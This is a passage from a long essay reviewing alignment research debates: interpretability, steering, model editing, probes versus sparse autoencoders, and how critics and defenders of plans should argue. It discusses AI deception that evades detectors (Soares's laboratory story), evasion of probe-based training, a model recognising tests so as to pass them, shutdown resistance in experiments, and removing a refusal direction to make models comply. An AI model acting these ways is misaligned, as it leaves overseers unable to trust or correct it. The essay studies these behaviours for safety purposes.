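runs to get a safe one. That is two runs if half of them go wrong, but 1,000 if 99.9% do, and if the training method always produces the fault, retraining never helps. So Yudkowsky's point is strongest if current methods nearly always fail on very capable systems, as he believes. Someone who expects them to work most of the time can accept everything he wrote about diagnosis and still find audits extremely useful.

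A diagnosis may also help developers change q. They can compare models from different training methods, or from different stages of one run, to see where the fault first appears. Højmark and colleagues did this for reward-seeking in o3, though without reading the model's internals. A contributor to the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested trying several approaches that might prevent misalignment and keeping those that look better according to the detector's results. The contributor accepted that repeatedly selecting this way would also make the detector less reliable, potentially much less.

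The competitor is a harder problem, because an audit stops only the developer who carries it out. If evidence from inside models persuades sceptics, as Amodei hoped, a government might stop the competitor too. This political remedy would only give people time to find a technical one.

### Training against what the tools show

Developers could also use their tools during training, by penalising a model whenever its internals show a sign of bad thinking. Yudkowsky objected that this favours models that don't think this way, but also models that do without showing the sign, since both avoid the penalty. Suppose that 40 models in 100 plan some harm and show it, and that the penalty makes 30 of them harmless but only hides the plans of the other ten. There are now fewer dangerous models, but the developers can't find the ones that are left. We can't tell from his argument how the 40 would divide,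 and the case for or against such training depends heavily on that.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's whole list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He thought that Yudkowsky knew little about the state of the field and was "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability", both about how much researchers could come to understand and about what they could do with it. He agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too optimistic, so he might have sympathised with a less confident version. More specifically, he objected that Yudkowsky tends to attack one way of carrying out a project, such as using interpretability tools in training, when future researchers will be free to choose another. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky readily assumes a future AI will find some way to cause trouble but gives future researchers much less credit for finding ways to prevent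 it. Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply is more useful for seeing where the two men differ than for judging who is right.

Experiments have produced both outcomes Yudkowsky described. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), training with a lie detector made models either honest or evasive, depending on how accurate the detector was and how closely training kept the model to its starting point. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a more realistic programming task.

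Such training is a form of the feedback on process described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Goodfire researchers have since tried it on false factual claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of the open model Gemma 3 12B to flag claims it had just written that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. The main part of the reward came from other probes, which scored the retraction or correction. These probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score just by changing its own internals.

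The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of that came from corrections at the time of use:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Corrections inserted while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| False claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted | 13 |
| Change in the trained model's ordinary answers | 10 |

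For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes about 90 without the probes running alongside it. The side effects were small. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and other benchmarks hardly changed. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading by a large model with web search.

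The probes also still worked after training. They ranked corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model's activity or the original's, which suggests that the model had learned the intended behaviour and had not learned to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that this might change with more training, since theirs lasted only 360 steps. The result answers Yudkowsky's objection for faults such as getting dates wrong, which involve no plan for the model to protect. It is weaker evidence about a model that can work out what the probes are for and has a goal that defeating them would serve.

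### Deception without a deceptive part

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought a penalty for deception could fail even if no model learned to hide from the detector. He argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If an AI has goals its operators would object to, misleading them would help it reach those goals. That is a fact about the AI's situation, and developers are trying to build a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts.

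Soares illustrated this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for the human staff of a biology laboratory. Its training has taught it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. It notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The delays happen because people check the lists, but the AI's training stops it from following that thought very far. Another part of the system detects only that work has stalled, so it restates the problem in abstract form and tries to solve it there, which has often helped before. In this form, the laboratory is a network of points and weighted connections, some of which represent members of staff and how carefully they check. A general-purpose solver then finds a schedule that avoids the delay, and so the AI gets round its reviewers without ever thinking about deceiving anyone.

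Developers could hardly delete any of these steps, because asking why work has stalled and looking at a problem from another angle are part of reasoning well. A detector that reacted to every abstract network of this kind would also damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes.

Soares called the story fanciful and did not expect real systems to think like this. He claimed that any set of mental tools good enough for hard research can combine in some way that nobody anticipated. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI's nearest way around its training would be an elaborate translation rather than something far more mundane, and Soares thought the question was fair. Xu also believed that most people who wanted honest AI planned to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major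 laboratories who thought a penalty might well be enough. He expected honest reporting to run into a similar problem, because an AI may understand its reasoning perfectly and not care about reporting it.

The story is a stronger objection to removing deception than to detecting it. Someone with a complete translation of the network could notice that some of the points represented staff. Soares agreed that developers who understood an AI's thinking deeply enough could catch such combinations as they formed, though he thought this would take far more mastery than people expected. He also assumed that deception would serve the AI's goals. The other solution he considered was to make that assumption false, so that however hard the AI thought about whether to deceive its operators, it would correctly conclude that it should not.

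### Giving the search a new target

Wentworth had already suggested how interpretability might bring this about. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he complained that people who propose complicated alignment schemes often add that these schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools. He thought anyone with such tools could skip the scheme and set the AI's goal directly.

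His proposal assumes that the network represents the world in concepts that people would recognise, and that it contains a general search process that can work towards any goal it receives. Developers would find the network's own concept for what they want, such as the user's intentions, then find the search process and rewire it to pursue that concept.

If this worked, it would eliminate inner misalignment, since training would no longer determine the model's goal, but developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expected developers to find "user intention" more easily than "human values" among a network's concepts. They would probably also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, so that a half-formed search did not become dangerous before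 they set its goal.

Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people worry about would contain such a search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the result depends mostly on how it chooses which plans to consider, and a new target would not necessarily change how it chooses them. Wentworth replied that a search can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, someone who ignores the walls can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and the same formula works wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people can redirect their efforts to new goals. Within a couple of years, one man he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah came to accept that a network could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected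 real networks to be much more specialised.

The chess program Stockfish shows how an AI specialised for one goal could perform poorly when given another. It searches through possible moves, but it gets much of its strength from rules for judging who is winning and from tables of solved endgames. Another reader observed that if Stockfish were retargeted to collect as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but most of this knowledge would be useless. An AI with a new target might similarly pursue it far less well than rival systems pursued theirs. A third reader thought that it could still do well enough, provided developers could retarget all the systems that mattered.

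Retargeting also needs nearly complete interpretability tools, which I find a more serious disadvantage for the near future. Developers must find both the concept and the search before they can change anything. Shah noted that debate could use much less complete tools. If a debater can show only that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen, the judge has useful evidence.

### Steering a trait up or down

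Researchers have edited the internals of models, but the changes they have made are much narrower than changing a goal. One method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can subtract such a vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, they add it during further training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights should change less to produce it.

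Earlier tests had found that preventative steering preserved general ability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured how it affected a model's refusal of harmful requests. They trained three open models on data that taught sycophancy or false claims, which raised the trait to 89–100% on their scale. They then repeated the training with the vector added at various strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering.

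| Model and trait | Trait after steering | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Successful harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, false claims | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false claims | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
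| Qwen2.5 14B, false claims | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against false claims changed the models' refusals far more than it changed the trait. The change was an unintended improvement, and may be partly because the training data had damaged refusals and steering limited the damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that went in different directions. On a second test, the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Scores for coherence and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen nothing unusual. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

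Subtracting the vector during use brought both traits below 6% on all three models, but the researchers applied it to the original models, which already showed the traits only 4–34% of the time. With one model, it also reduced the coherence of answers to 40%. This kind of steering works only while someone keeps applying it. Barez and colleagues add that a vector derived from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and that nothing indicates when it stops working.

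### Editing what a model knows

Editing changes the weights, so nobody has to keep applying it. An early method, ROME, starts by finding where a model stores a fact. Researchers add noise to the input until the model loses the fact, then restore the original activity one layer at a time to see which layer brings it back. They then alter one table of weights in that layer, W, by adding a simple correction:

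W′ = W + uvᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + (v·x)u.

Here x is the activity entering the layer, v is a direction that matches the fact, and u is the change the researchers want in the output. Any other input that overlaps with v also gets some of the change. Random directions among 4,096 neurons have an overlap of 1/64, as given earlier, so one edit hardly disturbs an unrelated fact. But if the disturbances from many edits are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, and after 4,096 edits it is about as large as one deliberate change. Real facts are not random directions, and related ones probably overlap more. According to Barez and colleagues, ROME and similar early methods substantially harmed models' general abilities, while newer ones, such as AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026), have largely reduced the harm.

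Removing a whole subject is more relevant to safety than correcting a fact. PISCES, a method from 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features linked to a subject. It then finds the weights that write those features into the model's activity and rebuilds those weights with the features reversed. This reduced accuracy on the unwanted subject to near chance and left general abilities mostly intact. Certain prompts may still draw out some of the knowledge, and anything the autoencoder's features miss stays in the model.

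Many of these experiments leave open how long such changes last. Tang and colleagues did not train their models further after steering them, nor did Prasad and colleagues after their 360 steps. The evidence from ordinary safety training is discouraging, because such training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and later training on an unrelated task can bring the ability back by accident.

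The most durable result that Barez and colleagues describe came from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, not from removing knowledge afterward. Researchers filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted acquiring the ability after 10,000 steps of deliberate training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering works for a subject that has its own documents, but it would be much harder to apply to deception if Soares is right that an AI could arrive at deception through the same general reasoning its developers want it to learn.

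## Does interpretability do better than simpler methods?

Some methods, such as filtering training data, require no knowledge of a model's internals. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) went through Nanda's list of uses for interpretability and concluded that, for most of them, people would probably do better without it.

One use on the list was predicting what future models will be able to do. The standard example is that small language models suddenly learn, partway through training, to continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that researchers can detect this jump with ordinary measurements, by tracking the loss and asking the model to copy random sequences. Finding the attention heads responsible helped to explain the jump but didn't predict it. Similarly, he thought that if a laboratory announced it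 had caught a GPT model deceiving people, the laboratory would most likely have done so with ordinary prompts.

In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël still thought this was basically right. He could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and the first major audits for deception had come from behavioural tests. But he was no longer confident this would stay true, and he had become more hopeful about probes and steering.

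### Can an explanation be short enough to read?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) gave a reason to expect such disappointments. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short covered everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. If it left out unusual cases, it would miss those where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do.

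This is a good argument against expecting one readable account of a whole model, but a weaker one against expecting a short answer to a single question. A full description of a ship's hull may take thousands of pages, but "there is no hole below the waterline" is one sentence. Someone still has to inspect the whole hull before saying so, and for a neural network, another machine would probably have to do the inspection.

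Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the field's record, calling the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but in one 2020 test they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

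Yet they favoured one way of working with a model's internals, representation engineering, which detects and steers traits such as honesty through patterns spread across many neurons. They object to explaining a model by building up from its neurons and circuits.

### Benefits that nobody can list in advance

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with Charbel-Raphaël's way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers had chosen it. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability.

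Electricity and astronomy are famous because studying them led to useful results, so they don't show how often curiosity does so, or how soon. Ngo's reply justifies keeping some people on the problem, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a safety method this year. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* comes to a similar view. It accepts much of the pessimism about reverse-engineering networks, but objects that Charbel-Raphaël extended that pessimism to more modest ways of studying internals and undervalued speculative bets.

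In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputed the claim that networks are too complex to understand. He argued that the job should be easier than biology, which biologists have not given up on, because people built these networks and can measure every part of them. Potts is optimistic about the field, but he conceded that it had no safety successes to cite. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits was involved. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

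### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. The task was to tell from a model's internal activity whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

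An ordinary linear probe did better than the autoencoder's features. The probe, which can draw on all of the activity at one layer, scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, partly because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than the ordinary probe, ranking about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

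The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of prompt, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared two hypothetical researchers on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The first could choose from five ordinary methods, and the second could also choose a classifier built on autoencoder features. For each task, both picked the method that did best on validation examples and applied it to new ones. With plenty of data, the second researcher chose the autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. The extra option brought no meaningful gain when examples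 were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. Ordinary probes also did better on average when some training labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs. They could find flaws in datasets too, including the kind that the question-mark feature had revealed. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that some future kind of autoencoder might still prove useful.

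We don't know the true features of real models, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data fairly well even when almost all the features it has learned are wrong.

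Critics of interpretability often cite these results, but a linear probe also reads a model's internals. The experiments count against one elaborate way of reading them. They don't show that developers could do as well using only inputs and outputs, or that monitoring a model requires understanding it. The probe for harmful intent works without any explanation of how the model recognizes that intent.

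### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Comparisons of steering do include methods that never look inside. In the benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*, a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is

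3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any rating is zero. Suppose that strong steering fills an answer with the bridge but damages everything else, for ratings of 2, 1 and 1. It scores 1.2. A prompt that brings in the bridge less fully but leaves the answer otherwise perfect, for ratings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The only other method that came close was a new one that they had trained on labelled examples of each concept.

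Two papers from May 2026 narrow the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad labels had hurt the autoencoders' results. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept only the best-matched of the rest, so their result doesn't show that a developer will find a good feature for any concept they need.

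Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what a prompt does to a model's activity. Most steering methods add the same amount of a direction, z, at every token. A prompt changes the activity a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore let the strength depend on the activity, A, at each token:

steered activity = A + α · max(0, w·A + b) · z

Here α sets the overall strength, and training chooses w, b and z so that the result imitates a successful prompt. This method compared well with prompting on AxBench and on steering a model's persona, but prompting did better on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training uses answers to prompts that worked, so developers need a good prompt before they can replace it with this method.

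*From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that few studies have compared steering with fine-tuning, and it considers steering attractive mainly because it is local and reversible. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. Safety researchers often want a change that they cannot get by prompting. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may not work, because a tester might write the same prompt.

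### Where looking inside has helped

In 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this work as an example for the field to follow. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

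The 8% may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour, since steering can itself cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. Still, the behavioural tests were no longer informative, and making them realistic enough to fool the model would have been hard. This is the clearest case so far of access to a model's internals helping a safety team when the obvious alternatives were inadequate.

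In another case, the simplest method was enough. Some models had resisted being shut down in experiments, and Nanda's team wanted to know whether this was a sign of something sinister. As Nanda told Wiblin, they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating its maths problems as a task it had to finish first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the project there. Reading what a model writes works only while models write down the reasoning that matters.

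In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results for sparse autoencoders. They suggest that autoencoders may work poorly for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but well for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits much of the evidence. Autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent, a concept defined beforehand, but helped auditors discover a planted goal. Charbel-Raphaël also credits a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who found unfamiliar concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. He had previously thought that people could learn almost nothing new about the world in this way.

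In at least one exception, an autoencoder did better than the alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues used it in 2024 to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for search patterns. People could easily have specified this concept in advance. Smith and colleagues regard the result as a somewhat niche success with an unusually simple concept.

### Measurable tasks or full understanding?

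These results changed what Google DeepMind's interpretability team does. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores for copying a model's activity accurately with few features, and later judged that it had learned little from those scores. Each project now needs a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal. Researchers try prompting, probes and steering first, and turn to anything more complicated only if these fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers were working in this pragmatic way.

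Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

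Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained new, sparse models to do this, so the comparison makes the newer work look better than it is. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that the field can devise.

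One reader doubted that it made sense to aim to answer any question about a network reliably, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere in it, which takes more detail than a person can handle. If the aim is only to give better-supported answers than today's, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another reader thought the ambitious work was worth keeping because models trained against simple signals may learn to evade them, and deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

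In 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticised pragmatic interpretability, the compromise between the two camps. Interpretability research takes extra work because it studies a model's internals, but the pragmatic programme compares it with black-box methods that don't require that work. The programme therefore keeps any method that beats those baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand how the model works. The essay's example is Anthropic's verbaliser. Nobody can trace parts of its descriptions to particular parts of the model's activity, and it can make things up, so it could fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

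Judging methods only by their current scores could lead researchers to abandon a promising one. Suppose a probe scores 80 on some task and improves by 1 point a year, while circuit tracing scores 40 and improves by 10. Circuit tracing would overtake the probe in the fifth year, but a team that dropped it for scoring lower today would never find out. However, a method that will stay at 40 forever would have the same score today. The field has also suffered from not comparing methods, since researchers did a great deal of work on sparse autoencoders before anyone compared them carefully with linear probes.

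Google DeepMind had partly answered this objection in advance. A proxy task can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The team also says that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, but it wants that work to produce results on tasks within about ten years. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have met such a condition. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The danger that the 2026 essay describes is therefore real, but teams can avoid it if they keep tasks that test understanding even when other tasks are easier to do well on.

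### Does interpretability speed up AI?

Charbel-Raphaël also argued that interpretability might do harm by making AI more capable. Insights into how networks work can help engineers build better ones, and he expected this to be easier than using the insights for safety, because capability is much easier to measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also lists capability gains among the field's risks.

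The best evidence that interpretability research speeds up AI progress comes from Potts, who defends the research and lists improvements that came out of it to show that it is useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image networks to find a classifier that set a record. The discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Close study of how transformers keep track of word order helped make today's very long inputs possible, though Potts counts this as interpretability only in a broad sense. For anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, these improvements count against interpretability research.

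But none of this measures how much sooner any ability arrived, and engineers might have found the same improvements by trial and error. In his later review, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that he had probably been wrong about the harm. He doubted that the improved designs would matter much compared with the gains from scale, and he expected little boost to capabilities even if sparse autoencoders became useful. He did not rule out that interpretability might lead to training methods that need far less data.

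A similar objection to Ngo's defence of curiosity was that curiosity had driven most of AI's progress. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set this aside to pursue measurable scores. He granted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. If he is right, understanding has contributed less to the speed of AI than its critics fear, which also makes Potts's list of successes less impressive.

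Two other harms are easier to document. Researchers found that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, and that removing this direction makes the model comply. Anyone with an open model's weights can use this finding. Progress in interpretability has also made some people overconfident. Charbel-Raphaël quotes a report that at least one policy memo dismissed AI safety advocates as silly on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had been solved.

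## What must a critic prove, and what must a defender prove?

Most of the objections so far defeat some version of amplification or interpretability, and most of the replies propose another. This exchange can go on indefinitely unless people say what would end it, which Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares have all tried to do.

### Christiano's prize

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so one more would not have told him much. He wanted people to point out a problem, explore the plausible responses, and show that natural attempts to fix it "systematically fail". Unlike an ordinary objection, which shows that one version of the scheme fails, such an argument would cover every version people might try.

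Dai asked how anyone could show this, since a mathematical proof would apply to only one formal statement of the problem, and another statement might capture the same worry and have a solution. Christiano replied that informal reasoning would be enough if it supported the informal conclusion that nobody would find a way round the problem. One such argument had already persuaded him. It concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Some repairs to the method adjusted the weights, but another researcher argued that a slightly wrong weight would ruin the result, which made Christiano doubt every repair of that kind.

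His own list of possible dealbreakers shows how one objection can rule out several solutions at once. Important parts of human thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely. If only one of these were true, the scheme could still either split those parts or learn them whole. Amplification might also need the deeper theory of thinking that MIRI was looking for, in which case it would not have avoided MIRI's problems.

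This standard is less one-sided than it looks, because Christiano let critics assume strange situations and adversaries. He hoped for a method that people could know would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions. If v is a version of the scheme and s is a situation it might face, the two sides have to show opposite things:

- critic: for every v, there is some s in which v fails;
- defender: there is some v that works in every s.

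One of these must be true, but people may be unable to show either. Christiano gave $5,000 to Dai for his points about learning corrigibility in small pieces, $3,000 to the reader who argued that a useful tree could probably run any program, and $2,000 to Saunders for explaining a constraint on the design. He found the criticisms useful but kept working on amplification, so he evidently did not think anyone had met the full standard.

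### Conditions that must hold together

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique ends with the defender's side of the problem. He would have taken a practical interest in the scheme if he had believed roughly the following:

1. Developers can build AI that imitates people, and teams of such imitations, before some other AI causes a catastrophe.
2. The imitations stay as good as the people they imitate, even though they are imperfect.
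3. Together they are powerful enough to end the danger from other AI, and their good intentions guide the whole team.
4. Developers can get faithful imitations, either from one AI they trust with the job or from many they don't trust.
5. A method that uses untrusted AIs needs very few reliable people, perhaps 100.
6. That method slows computation by something like 20 times, not a million.

A single version of the scheme has to meet all the conditions. An exact imitation of a person would meet the second condition, but Yudkowsky thought producing one would take an AI so powerful that the first condition would fail. A rough imitation is easier to build in time but may lose the person's goodness. Dai's objection about the size of the pieces has the same form, since a single size has to be both safe and capable.

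Meeting the fourth condition might make amplification unnecessary. Yudkowsky asked why developers who can trust one AI to imitate people faithfully wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. A reader in the prize discussion similarly suggested that if distillation can preserve a person's values through every round, perhaps developers could copy those values into a powerful system and skip the rounds. The reply was that distillation starts with a powerful, aligned team and only has to make it faster. If developers can manage without that starting point, they don't need amplification.

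Yudkowsky's list is a reasonable test for a finished scheme but a severe one for a research programme. He admitted he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. Christiano agreed that his scheme did not yet work, and said the question was which directions were most promising. The last two conditions also apply mainly to the competition between predictors, which Christiano had largely abandoned in favour of informed oversight and worst-case reliability. These would also have to work in the same system as the rest of the scheme.

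### Soares's hard bits

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argued that most alignment research left out the most important condition, even if it met many others. He thinks the hard problem is a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. On this view, a plan has to explain why alignment would survive such a change.

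Some plans try to avoid the problem, for example by splitting the work among narrow AI services. Soares thought others assumed it wouldn't arise. He included the work on eliciting latent knowledge among these, because it seemed to assume that a model gains its abilities through gradient descent while the reporter learns alongside it. Humans gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, and an AI might also gain abilities in a way its training doesn't track. Soares made these criticisms in invented conversations with other researchers, and warned that he might have misrepresented their views.

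Soares thought interpretability would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it easy to aim the AI at a chosen concept, and people understood the AI well enough to aim it. He doubted all three but still wanted much more work on interpretability, since the tools could support some other plan.

Soares also proposed a test easier than full alignment, building a highly capable AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would want such an AI, but the test is easier because diamond is easy to define and the AI would not have to accept correction. Soares thought success would be an enormous advance because it would show that people can keep a powerful system directed at something they chose.

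Christiano found the objection too vague to use. He asked what the AI would be computing when the reporter lost track of it. He had considered several ways for a model to gain abilities outside gradient descent, and none seemed fatal to his approach. Wentworth objected that if the hard part is stating the problem concretely, a method that starts from concrete problems will miss it. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not a formal definition, and that a real pattern should appear in at least one particular case. A reader said that Christiano was demanding concrete problems from Soares and Yudkowsky, who were demanding concrete solutions from him. Christiano didn't think this was quite right, since his team was writing specific algorithms and looking for cases where they failed.

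Christiano has the better case about procedure, because nobody can design a plan to withstand a failure that nobody has described. But Soares could still be right that such a failure will happen, so a defender who has answered every concrete objection has not shown that the plan is safe.

### Is the first serious failure fatal?

How much a defender must show in advance depends on what people can learn as they go. In his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the history of neural networks to explain his pessimism. For decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually discovered that the much simpler function max(x, 0) works far better, and adopted it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment may have simple, robust solutions too, but that people will face the "first critical try" before they find them.

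In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often treated as one. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they could learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet. He also expected training to continue as systems gradually became more intelligent, so no method would have to carry over from weak systems to very strong ones in a single jump.

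If Christiano is right, a defender needs a method that works on the next AI system and can be improved before the following one. But he conceded that no current plan was very likely to work without major changes. He also thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

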